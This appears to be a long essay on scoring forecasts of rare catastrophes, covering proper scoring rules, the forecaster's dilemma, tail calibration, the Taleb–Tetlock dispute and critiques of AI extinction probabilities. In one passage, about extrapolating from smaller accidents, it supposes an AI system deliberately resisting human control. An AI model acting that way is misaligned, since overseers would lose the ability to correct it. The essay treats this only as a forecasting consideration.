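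Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In this example, the Brier score will always favour a forecaster who says one in ten million over one who says 1%, and the log score will always favour the one who says 1%. Both rank 0.1% best. For a risk like human extinction, where ignoring a real danger is much worse than preparing too much, the log score's ranking seems more sensible. The choice of rule also matters when people train forecasting models. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the same models under different proper rules and got measurably different performance.

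### One outcome can decide the ranking

The log score's sensitivity to small probabilities also makes it unstable. Suppose two people have answered 80 ordinary questions with average log losses of 0.50 and 0.60, so the first leads by 8 points in total. On the next question, the first says one in a million and the second says 1%. If the event happens, the first person loses 13.8 points and the second loses 4.6. The difference of 9.2 is larger than the first person's 8-point lead. Under the Brier score, the same event would separate them by only 0.02.

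A penalty that large seems fair for someone who said one in a million, but bad luck can also hurt a forecaster whose probability was exactly right. If an event with a true chance of 0.1% happens, a person who said 0.1% falls 2.3 points behind a rival who said 1%. To catch up, that person would need to beat the rival by 0.1 points on each of 23 ordinary questions.

A forecast of zero is even worse, because if the event happens, the forecaster's average score becomes infinite and stays that way. An organiser can prevent this by setting a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%. But then the XPT's two median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2030, 0.02% and 0.0001%, would both become 0.1%.

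### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the extreme events that occurred can make skilled forecasters look worse than people who always predict calamity. Yet when a disaster happens, people look for whoever predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the few economists who had warned of one. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

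Ten thousand yes-or-no questions with a 0.1% chance each will produce about ten events. If only those ten are scored, a forecaster who says 100% every time gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who correctly says 0.1% gets 0.998, almost the worst score possible. The first forecaster's false alarms on the other 9,990 questions don't count.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of quantities. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn at random around a centre that also varied. One forecaster knew the centre each time and another knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. A third, the "extremist", knew the centre but deliberately forecast 2.5 standard deviations too high. Their average log scores were:

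| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Knows the long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. The problem is most serious when little about the outcome is predictable. When the centre closely determined the outcome, the forecaster who knew the centre ranked first even on the extremes.

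Real forecasts show the same pattern. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best overall did poorly when they scored only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters. On those quarters, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. They also cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

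If AI caused a catastrophe by 2100, that would be evidence for the experts' higher forecast. But a fair comparison would also have to count every other disaster that either group expected and that never happened.

### Weighting the outcomes that matter

An organiser who cares most about catastrophes might keep all the questions but multiply the score by a large weight whenever a catastrophe happens. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the weight is w if the event happens and 1 if it does not. A forecaster who believes p and reports q then has an expected Brier loss of

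wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest at q = wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a weight of 100, someone who believes 0.1% should report 9.1%. With a weight of 1,000, they should report 50%. Lerch and colleagues give the general result, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011: a weight that varies with the outcome makes any proper score improper, because the forecaster does best by multiplying their honest distribution by the weight and rescaling it.

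In the extreme case, forecasters are judged only on events that happened, so non-events have zero weight and the best report is always 100%. Extinction is the opposite case because nobody would survive to score it. The event has zero weight, and forecasters score best by reporting 0%.

Weights don't encourage dishonest forecasts if the organiser attaches them to questions in advance rather than to outcomes. Suppose forecasters give a full probability distribution for the number of people AI systems will kill next year. The organiser can turn each distribution into a series of yes-or-no forecasts (more than ten deaths, more than a thousand, more than a million), take the Brier score on each and count the million-death score 100 times. That weight applies whether or not a million people die, so it also multiplies the penalty for a false alarm by 100. Forecasters therefore still get their best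 expected score on every question by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* does this for every possible threshold at once. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome, the score is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. The expression after w(z) is simply the Brier score for the threshold z. With all the weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, the most popular rule in meteorology for forecasts of quantities.

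The log score also has a proper weighted version, the *censored likelihood score*. It equals the usual log score when the outcome is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise depends only on the total probability the forecaster gave to outcomes below it. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, this score put the forecasters back in the right order, with 0.16 for the one who knew the centre, 0.20 for the one who knew the long-run distribution and 2.21 for the extremist.

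Proper weights reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, but they do little to make the comparison more reliable. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the most powerful test between two fixed forecasts compares the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between their log scores already makes this comparison. The earlier estimate of 445 questions to tell 0.1% from 1% was based on that difference, so another scoring rule is unlikely to reduce the number much.

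Weighting can even make a score worse at identifying the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that very large outcomes were fairly likely. They compared a forecast that partly allowed for this with one that ignored it. As they moved the weight to higher thresholds, the weighted scores became less likely to identify the better forecast, and two of the three they tested increasingly favoured the worse one. This happens because, once the threshold is above every outcome in the sample, the forecast that gave a lower probability of exceeding it gets the better score. A heavily weighted question about AI catastrophe would likewise favour the forecaster who gave the lower probability, for as long as no catastrophe happened.

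### Wrong tails with nearly perfect scores

Forecasts of whole distributions have a further problem that no fixed amount of data can solve. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail (how quickly the probabilities shrink as outcomes get larger) and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

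Suppose, for example, that the true chance of an accident causing more than x units of damage is e^(−x). A forecaster reports a blend of 999,999 parts of this distribution and one part of another, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)², which falls much more slowly. For ordinary accidents, the blend is almost identical to the truth. For damage above 30 units, the true chance is about one in ten trillion, while the forecaster's figure is about one in a billion, 11,000 times higher. Yet the expected log score is at most one millionth worse than the best possible. By the arithmetic used for rare events, it would take at least three million accidents, on average, to detect the mistake.

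The forecaster could shrink the false part further and bring the expected score even closer to perfect, but the tail would still be too heavy far enough out, because any share of the slower distribution eventually dominates. Brehmer and Strokorb's proof uses the same kind of blend. They show that for any proper rule, blending in a share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution adds at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount to the expected loss, and this goes to zero as λ does. The conditions are mild: expected scores must be finite, the permitted forecasts must include one with a heavier tail than the truth, and blends of permitted forecasts must also be permitted.

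With catastrophes, the more worrying mistake is to leave out a heavy tail that exists. The log score penalizes this mistake even less in this example. If the blend were the true distribution, a forecaster who ignored its heavy-tailed part would lose less than 0.0000002 in expected log score.

Using several scoring rules together doesn't help. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove that if a collection of proper rules always kept forecasts with wrong tails a fixed distance from a perfect score, the gap between some forecasts and the truth would have to be infinite. Such a collection might distinguish right tails from wrong ones, but it would be useless for ranking forecasters who were all somewhat wrong.

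The theorem does not rule out scoring less extreme features of a distribution. For example, banks estimate the loss they will exceed in only 1% of cases and their average loss in those cases, called the *expected shortfall*. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes scoring rules that are proper for the two numbers together, and extends the method to other measures of the tail beyond a fixed level. A bank can use these rules because it has enough trading days to observe the worst 1%.

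A single yes-or-no question, such as the XPT's on an AI catastrophe, does not have this problem. The forecast is one number, and its expected Brier score is close to the best possible only if that number is close to the true probability. The difficulty there is the shortage of outcomes. The theorem would matter if forecasters instead had to give a probability distribution for the number of deaths.

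### Checks borrowed from weather forecasting

Weather services must forecast extreme rain despite these results, and statisticians have developed ways to examine the tail directly. Allen and colleagues propose two checks on outcomes above a high threshold, which they together call *tail calibration*.

The check on *occurrence* divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The check on *severity* compares how far each of these outcomes exceeded the threshold with the distribution the forecast implied for such cases. For instance, one in ten of these outcomes should fall in the worst tenth of that distribution. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster who gives every level of extreme rain twice its true chance can still pass on severity,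 and one who is right about how often extreme rain falls can be badly wrong about how much falls.

Allen and colleagues tried the checks on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts had average CRPS values within about 1% of each other. The method with the slightly better score produced forecasts with far too light tails, while the other fitted the extremes much better. Someone choosing by CRPS alone would have picked the wrong method for flood warnings. The highest threshold, 15 mm of rain, was at about the 99.5th percentile of past readings, so this finding rests on roughly 400 extreme cases.

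Passing these checks shows that a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, but reliability does not require much skill. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day will pass, just as someone who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

Other measures apply to yes-or-no warnings instead of probabilities. They use the hit rate H, the share of events that a forecaster warned about, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-events with a warning. Many standard measures of this kind become useless for rare events. One divides the correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. If an event has a 0.1% chance and two forecasters both have a hit rate of 50%, the one with a false-alarm rate of 16% scores 0.003 and the one with a rate of 31% scores 0.002. Both scores go to zero as events get rarer.

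Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal dependence indices*, proposed measures that avoid this collapse. The simplest is

(ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H),

which is 1 for a forecaster who catches every event while sometimes correctly staying silent, and 0 for one whose warnings are no better than chance. The two forecasters above get 0.45 and 0.26, however rare the event is. An examiner needs enough events to estimate the hit rate, though, and has to turn each probability into a warning or no warning. If the cut-off for a warning were 5%, the XPT's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, would both count as no warning.

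None of these tools works for an event that has never happened. The hit rate is zero divided by zero, and there are no outcomes to check severity against. The occurrence ratio is zero for anyone who gave the event a nonzero chance. An analyst can still ask whether the absence of events is surprising, but it isn't surprising if the forecast was 3%.

One way around the lack of data is to lower the threshold, for example by counting AI accidents that killed at least ten people, and then extrapolate to larger ones. Hydrologists extrapolate in this way to estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record. This is reasonable if the same processes produce moderate and extreme floods. But an AI system that deliberately resisted human control might cause harm in a way that no smaller accident had, and the record of those accidents would then be a poor guide to the risk.

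## Does skill on yes-or-no questions say anything about extreme losses?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that AI systems will kill more than 1,000 people next year, and the true probability is 1%. No other forecast has a better expected score. But someone preparing for such an accident would also want to know whether it might kill 2,000 people or two million. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argues that skill in forecasting tournaments therefore doesn't help with extreme events. Philip Tetlock, whose project won the US intelligence tournaments, disagrees. The two were once co-authors but later exchanged hostile papers in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

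### Binary and open-ended outcomes

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries", which have a yes-or-no outcome, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss can take many values. Excerpts in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* give examples. A presidential election is binary because only one candidate can win. A company's profit is vanilla, so someone who correctly predicts that the company will be profitable may have no idea whether it will make $1 or $10 billion. Likewise, a few observers in the early 20th century saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill 20 million people.

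According to the paper, people faced with a hard question about the size of a loss tend to answer an easier yes-or-no question instead, and using binary bets to protect against open-ended losses can be disastrous.

The collaboration then broke down. In 2020 Twitter posts, Tetlock blamed Taleb's manner of arguing, but also described a substantive disagreement. Tetlock thought nobody could set sensible priorities without assigning probabilities to extreme risks.

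### From a probability to an expected loss

Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020) sets out the mathematics. Let X be the size of a loss and K a threshold, such as 1,000 deaths. A yes-or-no forecast gives P(X > K), the chance that the loss exceeds K. The expected loss from events above K also depends on their size. The calculation splits each loss above K into K and the excess over K.

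1. The first part contributes K each time a loss exceeds the threshold, so on average it contributes K × P(X > K).
2. For the excess, count the units of loss one at a time. The unit at level x is lost only if the total loss exceeds x, which has probability P(X > x). Adding up all the units beyond K gives an integral.

So the expected loss from events above K is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

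In the example, the first term is 1,000 × 1%, or 10 deaths. The second depends on how quickly the probabilities fall beyond 1,000 deaths, and the yes-or-no forecast contains no information about that.

In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability P(X > x) falls slowly as x grows. The standard model is a power law, in which P(X > x) = P(X > K) × (K/x)ᵃ for every x above K. Making x ten times as large divides this probability by 1,000 if the exponent a is 3, but only by 10 if a is 1. For a above 1, the integral of P(X > x) from K to infinity equals K × P(X > K)/(a − 1). Adding this to the first term, K × P(X > K), gives a total of a/(a − 1) times the first term. For a at or below 1, the integral is infinite.

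| Exponent a | Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Multiple of the first term | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001% | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 0.03% | 3 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 0.08% | 11 | 110 |
| 1 or below | 0.1% or more | infinite | infinite |

The 1% forecast is correct in every row and would get the same score.

With thin tails, the gap almost disappears at high thresholds. For a normal distribution, losses beyond the threshold that one in ten exceeds average 1.37 times that threshold. At the threshold that one in 10,000 exceeds, the multiple is 1.06. Taleb suggests that psychologists overlooked the problem because they were used to distributions like this.

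The infinite row needs a qualification, because an accident cannot kill more people than there are. If the toll is capped at 8 billion, the multiple for a 1,000-death threshold is about 17 when a is 1 and about 5,700 when a is 0.5. Both multiples are still far too large for the first term to approximate the total.

The probability of a large loss and the expected loss from such outcomes can move in opposite directions. Taleb gives an example with a lognormal distribution, which is a skewed curve. Suppose the average loss stays at 100 while the spread parameter, σ, rises from 1 to 2. The chance that the loss exceeds 100 falls from 31% to 16%, but the expected loss from outcomes above 100 rises from 69 to 84 because those outcomes are much larger. Someone who saw only a correct forecast of the probability would conclude that the danger had halved.

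Investors have lost money despite being right about a yes-or-no question. In 2007 Morgan Stanley expected US property prices to collapse and placed trades that would pay off if prices fell moderately but lose heavily if they fell further. Prices collapsed, and the bank lost $10 billion. Taleb concludes from such cases that, under some distributions, a good record on binary forecasts is likely to indicate *worse* results in practice. The examples show that this can happen, but they don't establish how often it does.

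### The "masquerade" charge

Covid made the dispute more urgent. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) was mainly a reply to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had argued early in the pandemic for waiting for better data. It drew on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which examined the death tolls of major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail. The estimated tail exponent was below 1, so the fitted distribution has no finite average for a forecaster to predict.

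Averages are also unreliable when the exponent is slightly above 1. Taleb and colleagues calculate that, with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. The chance of exceeding a threshold is much easier to estimate, because each observation counts as 0 or 1 however large it is. Taleb and colleagues suggest that this is why many forecasters stick to yes-or-no questions. They call the use of superforecasting to assess extreme risks a "masquerade" and say that building up a picture of those risks from tournaments "violates elementary probability theory".

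Instead, they recommend *extreme value theory*, a set of methods for estimating the shape of a tail from the largest observations. To show that the exponent is stable, they repeatedly drew 30 pandemics at random from a list of 72 and got similar estimates each time.

A stable exponent may still leave the expected loss very uncertain. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 72 events and an estimate of 1.1, the plausible range would be about 0.84 to 1.36, and the multiple a/(a − 1) could be anywhere from about 4 to infinity. This matters less for pandemics if their exponent is well below 1, because the average is then useless anyway. For a risk with an exponent near 1, extreme value theory would face much the same problem as the forecasts it is supposed to replace.

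### Skill and alarm thresholds

Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that the tournaments were designed to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities on questions that resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. They compared dismissing this work to rejecting a way to improve people's eyesight by 30% because those people still could not see predators miles away. Better short-range forecasts might also help with larger dangers, for example by showing which small naval clashes are early signs of a war between the United States and China.

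They also pointed out that *The Black Swan* had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which used Brier scores to show that political experts were poorly calibrated. If Brier scores could show that experts lacked skill, they could presumably also show that other people had it, at least on the same kind of question.

Their main argument comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell real threats from false ones from the decision about when to sound the alarm. The figures below come from their hypothetical curves for tournament forecasters. (They print 67% where the table has 69%, but their own assumptions give 69%.)

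| Real threats flagged | False threats flagged by superforecasters | False threats flagged by ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 69% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Taleb wants society to accept many false alarms so that it misses almost nothing, which means choosing the bottom row. Tetlock's project tries to reduce the number of false alarms in every row. Tetlock and colleagues therefore see the two programmes as complementary, with forecasters supplying accuracy and policymakers deciding how many false alarms are worth tolerating.

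How much the skill helps depends on what share of real threats the government wants to catch. Suppose 1,000 possible threats come to its attention and one is real. If it accepts catching half of real threats, superforecasters would give it about 150 fewer false alarms than ordinary forecasters. If it insists on catching 99%, they would give it about 60 fewer, and it would still have to respond to about 900 false threats. The advantage at 99% looks better to the people whose harmless projects are under suspicion, since superforecasters would clear about 100 of these and ordinary forecasters only about 40.

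These curves mostly describe questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks toward zero for rarer events, though neither side knows where it starts to shrink. A forecaster with no skill flags real and false threats at the same rate, so flagging 99% of real threats would mean flagging 99% of false ones too. The distinction between skill and alarm thresholds would still be correct, but forecasters would have no skill to apply to these events.

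### Does precaution depend on probabilities?

If nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, one response is to avoid anything that might cause it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a version of this limited to *ruin*, meaning harm that is both systemic and irreversible, such as human extinction. They argue that an action suspected of risking ruin should not go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe.

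One reason is that small risks accumulate. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may seem acceptable for a single action, but repeating the action 10,000 times raises the chance to 63%, and repeating it 30,000 times raises it to 95%. The other reason is that ruin is permanent. Taleb and colleagues treat its harm as infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

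Tetlock and colleagues object that this lets anyone veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, by inventing a worst-case story about it. Preparing for every such story would be impossibly expensive, so someone has to decide which are too improbable to act on. That decision is a probability judgment even if nobody writes down a number.

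Taleb's side accepts that some risk claims must be filtered out. The paper on pandemics compares "frivolous risk claims" to frivolous lawsuits and limits precaution to systemic risks that grow by multiplication, as infections do. The test in the 2014 paper is similarly whether harm could spread through a connected world, which its authors think they can establish "without computing probabilities". They therefore favour severe limits on genetically modified crops but consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited.

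Looking at how harm spreads does rule out many claims without needing a probability, such as the claim that a bridge collapse could end civilisation. But a black hole that swallowed the Earth would be as systemic as harm can be, so the reason for running the collider must be that this outcome is extremely unlikely. Taleb and colleagues make a similar judgment from a track record when they write that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years.

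Treating harm as infinite also makes it impossible to choose between two actions that both risk ruin, because a one-in-a-trillion chance and a one-in-ten chance have the same infinite expected loss. Banning a technology could itself risk ruin, if the technology might have prevented a different catastrophe. On this point Tetlock has the better argument, because precaution needs at least rough probabilities. Those probabilities may only have to be accurate to within a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but the tournament record does not show that superforecasters can manage even that for very rare events.

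### Small errors in probability, large errors in loss

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected the proposed reconciliation. They deny that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary, and say Taleb refused to take part in the intelligence tournaments because it concluded the opposite. The 2013 abstract says that binaries capture real exposures poorly. That is a reason not to replace one with the other, but it does not show that knowing both would be useless.

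They also reject the term "false positive". They argue that it suits medical tests, but that a word like "war" does not define an event, because a war can have 200 casualties or a million. The natural response is to set an exact threshold, and their new result concerns what happens if the probability is then slightly wrong.

Suppose a government wants sea defences that only one flood in 10,000 will exceed. A forecaster picks a height that they believe meets this standard, but one flood in 1,000 will actually exceed it. The error in the probability is only 0.09 percentage points, and its expected Brier penalty is less than one millionth. For a power law, the height that meets the standard is 10^(1/a) times the one the forecaster picked:

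| Distribution of flood heights | How much higher the defences need to be |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 times |
| Power law, a = 3 | 2.2 times |
| Power law, a = 1 | 10 times |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 100 times |

(For the normal distribution, the table measures heights from the average.)

Taleb and colleagues prove that the error in the loss can even be infinite. They treat the probability as uncertain and average the loss that corresponds to each of its possible values. This average can be infinite because very small probabilities correspond to enormous losses.

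Whether skill on yes-or-no questions is informative about extreme losses depends on both the tail and how much the forecaster knows. The model represents a person's uncertainty with a beta distribution, which can reflect what they have learned from past cases. If they have seen one event in 100 cases, the average loss is infinite for any tail exponent of 1 or below. If they have seen ten events in 1,000 cases, the average is finite even for an exponent of 0.5, and only about 1.4 times the loss that corresponds to a probability of exactly 1%. So the error in the loss is much easier to control when there are enough data to estimate the probability with a small relative error, which is usually not the case for rare events.

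The probability of exceeding a threshold is one factor in the expected loss beyond it, so Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that being good at predicting that probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. Under a power law with an exponent a above 1, the expected loss beyond a threshold K is K × P(X > K) × a/(a − 1). If the exponent stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. The probability can mislead when the severity changes at the same time, as in the lognormal example.

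Forecasters can also answer questions at several thresholds. Taleb (2020) correctly objects that reproducing an open-ended payoff exactly would take infinitely many binary bets, but a planner may not need an exact answer. Seven questions, about whether AI will kill more than 1,000 people, more than 10,000, and so on up to a billion, would give the expected toll from events above 1,000 deaths to within a factor of ten if all seven probabilities were right. That assumption is weakest at the highest thresholds, where nobody has a track record.

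Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of the investment strategies he uses to profit from market crashes. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record proves nothing, then asked why superforecasters were not rich. The first point is reasonable, because a strategy that pays off only in rare crashes takes a very long time to evaluate. But the superforecasters' wealth would also be a track record, and it would provide little evidence about catastrophes.

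A more useful challenge was to show that better probabilities improve decisions. Taleb and colleagues doubt that revising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a US president might have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 5%. The pandemic revision would therefore change the decision, and the conflict revision would not. With an open-ended loss, however, the $20 billion is also a guess, and changing it would change the 5% cut-off.

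### Where the critique applies to AI

Taleb argues that a binary forecast is enough only if the harm is the same whenever the threshold is crossed. Human extinction comes close to meeting this condition. Fewer than 5,000 people would survive, so the death toll would be almost the same in every case. With a population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% implies 240 million. The probabilities and the expected deaths both differ by a factor of eight, and there is no tail of larger losses beyond the threshold to add.

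For graded harms, the critique matters more the further the threshold is below the worst possible outcome. The XPT's catastrophe question was about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, so the toll could be at most ten times the threshold. If death tolls follow a power law up to that limit, the expected toll is a multiple of the threshold times the probability of exceeding it. That multiple is 1.5 for an exponent of 3, 3.1 for 1.1 and 5.3 for 0.5. The two groups' median probabilities for 2100, 2.13% and 12%, differ by a factor of 5.6. A government using these forecasts would therefore have at least as much reason to find out which group was right as to study the shape of the tail.

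A yes-or-no question about whether an event will kill more than 1,000 people doesn't distinguish 1,500 deaths from several million. The same is true of questions about economic damage. A forecaster might be excellent at predicting whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cost more than $1 billion, but an insurer that relied only on that forecast could still go bankrupt, because the forecast doesn't estimate how far above $1 billion the losses could go.

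These comparisons count only people alive at the time. Taleb and colleagues argue that destroying everything is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because it also ends the future. On that view, extinction accounts for most of the harm in the catastrophe question. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests that roughly 18% of catastrophes would end in extinction for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. If extinction is also infinitely bad, a 0.38% chance of it and a 3% chance lead to the same decision, so it doesn't matter which group forecasts better. Their track records are useful only to someone who thinks the harm is finite, however large, and wants to weigh it against the benefits of AI.

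Both kinds of AI question lack data. Forecasting graded harms means estimating severity as well as probability, and extreme value theory can't be applied without data on past disasters. Cirillo and Taleb had data on 72 pandemics. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale, so neither a tournament record nor a fitted tail can show how bad the first one would be.

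## How far can very small probabilities for unprecedented events be trusted?

A forecaster who gives AI a 1% chance of causing human extinction has no past cases to cite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods works for extinction from AI.

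### No reference class and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a *reference class*. Estimates based on drivers from the same city, of the same age or with the same car might differ by about 20%, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Tetlock argued that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

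People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The choice of reference class can determine the answer, even when analysts have the history right. Suppose one analyst treats AI as one more major invention and counts 1,000 earlier ones that did not wipe out humanity. By the rule of three, this record excludes a risk above about 0.3% per invention. Another analyst thinks only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are comparable. Neither has caused human extinction, but two cases exclude only risks above 78%.

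A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it to the brain. Even a correct estimate would give no information about whether people would lose control of the system.

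That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. That 48-fold range is much wider than the eightfold gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, for example that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

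### Would a track record expose an inflated estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough for a forecaster to be trusted without giving reasons. They say nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that nobody can tell from a record whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates rare risks.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. They conclude that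 the second forecaster's exaggeration of small probabilities is "empirically undetectable".

Those figures are so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary questions affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule. Only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% matter, so an organiser could ask just those. This is still more than any tournament has asked, but the exaggeration is detectable in principle.

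The argument about aliens is harder to answer, because a thousand questions about other rare events might not show whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might *underestimate* the risk, on the grounds that those who want to restrict people's freedom have the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in politics, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

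### Probabilities for one-off events

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defends using probabilities for events that cannot be repeated. Alexander argues that everyone accepts statements such as "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050". But reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy is far less likely still. Distinguishing these cases in words takes more and more phrases, which listeners may not understand the same way. Percentages make the distinctions more clearly.

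In response to the common complaint that a number implies knowledge the forecaster doesn't have, Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes. His example is that the chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and people who want to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask. Policymakers should ask, because the amount of evidence affects whether it is worth waiting to learn more. Ten tosses of the biased coin could change the estimate a lot, while ten tosses of the fair coin should change nothing.

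Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, 17% is a better number than 38%, because events to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time. This is a good reply to someone who thinks all such numbers are meaningless, but it depends on a record of resolved questions. Astral Codex Ten gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, about 50 times the superforecasters' median, and there is no similar record to show which estimate is closer.

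Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it destroys the world at 50%, and that people who find this absurd must therefore know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The second point is right, but the 50% is questionable because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. If a person with no knowledge gave 50% each to extinction, a catastrophe with survivors, and neither, the total would be 150%.

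Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but they argue that these particular probabilities are too unreliable to justify government action.

### Policy without numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues use the case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show what can go wrong when officials avoid numbers. They argue that anyone who supports a policy must believe it is likely enough to succeed to be worth pursuing. Leaving out the number hides that judgment from people who might disagree with it.

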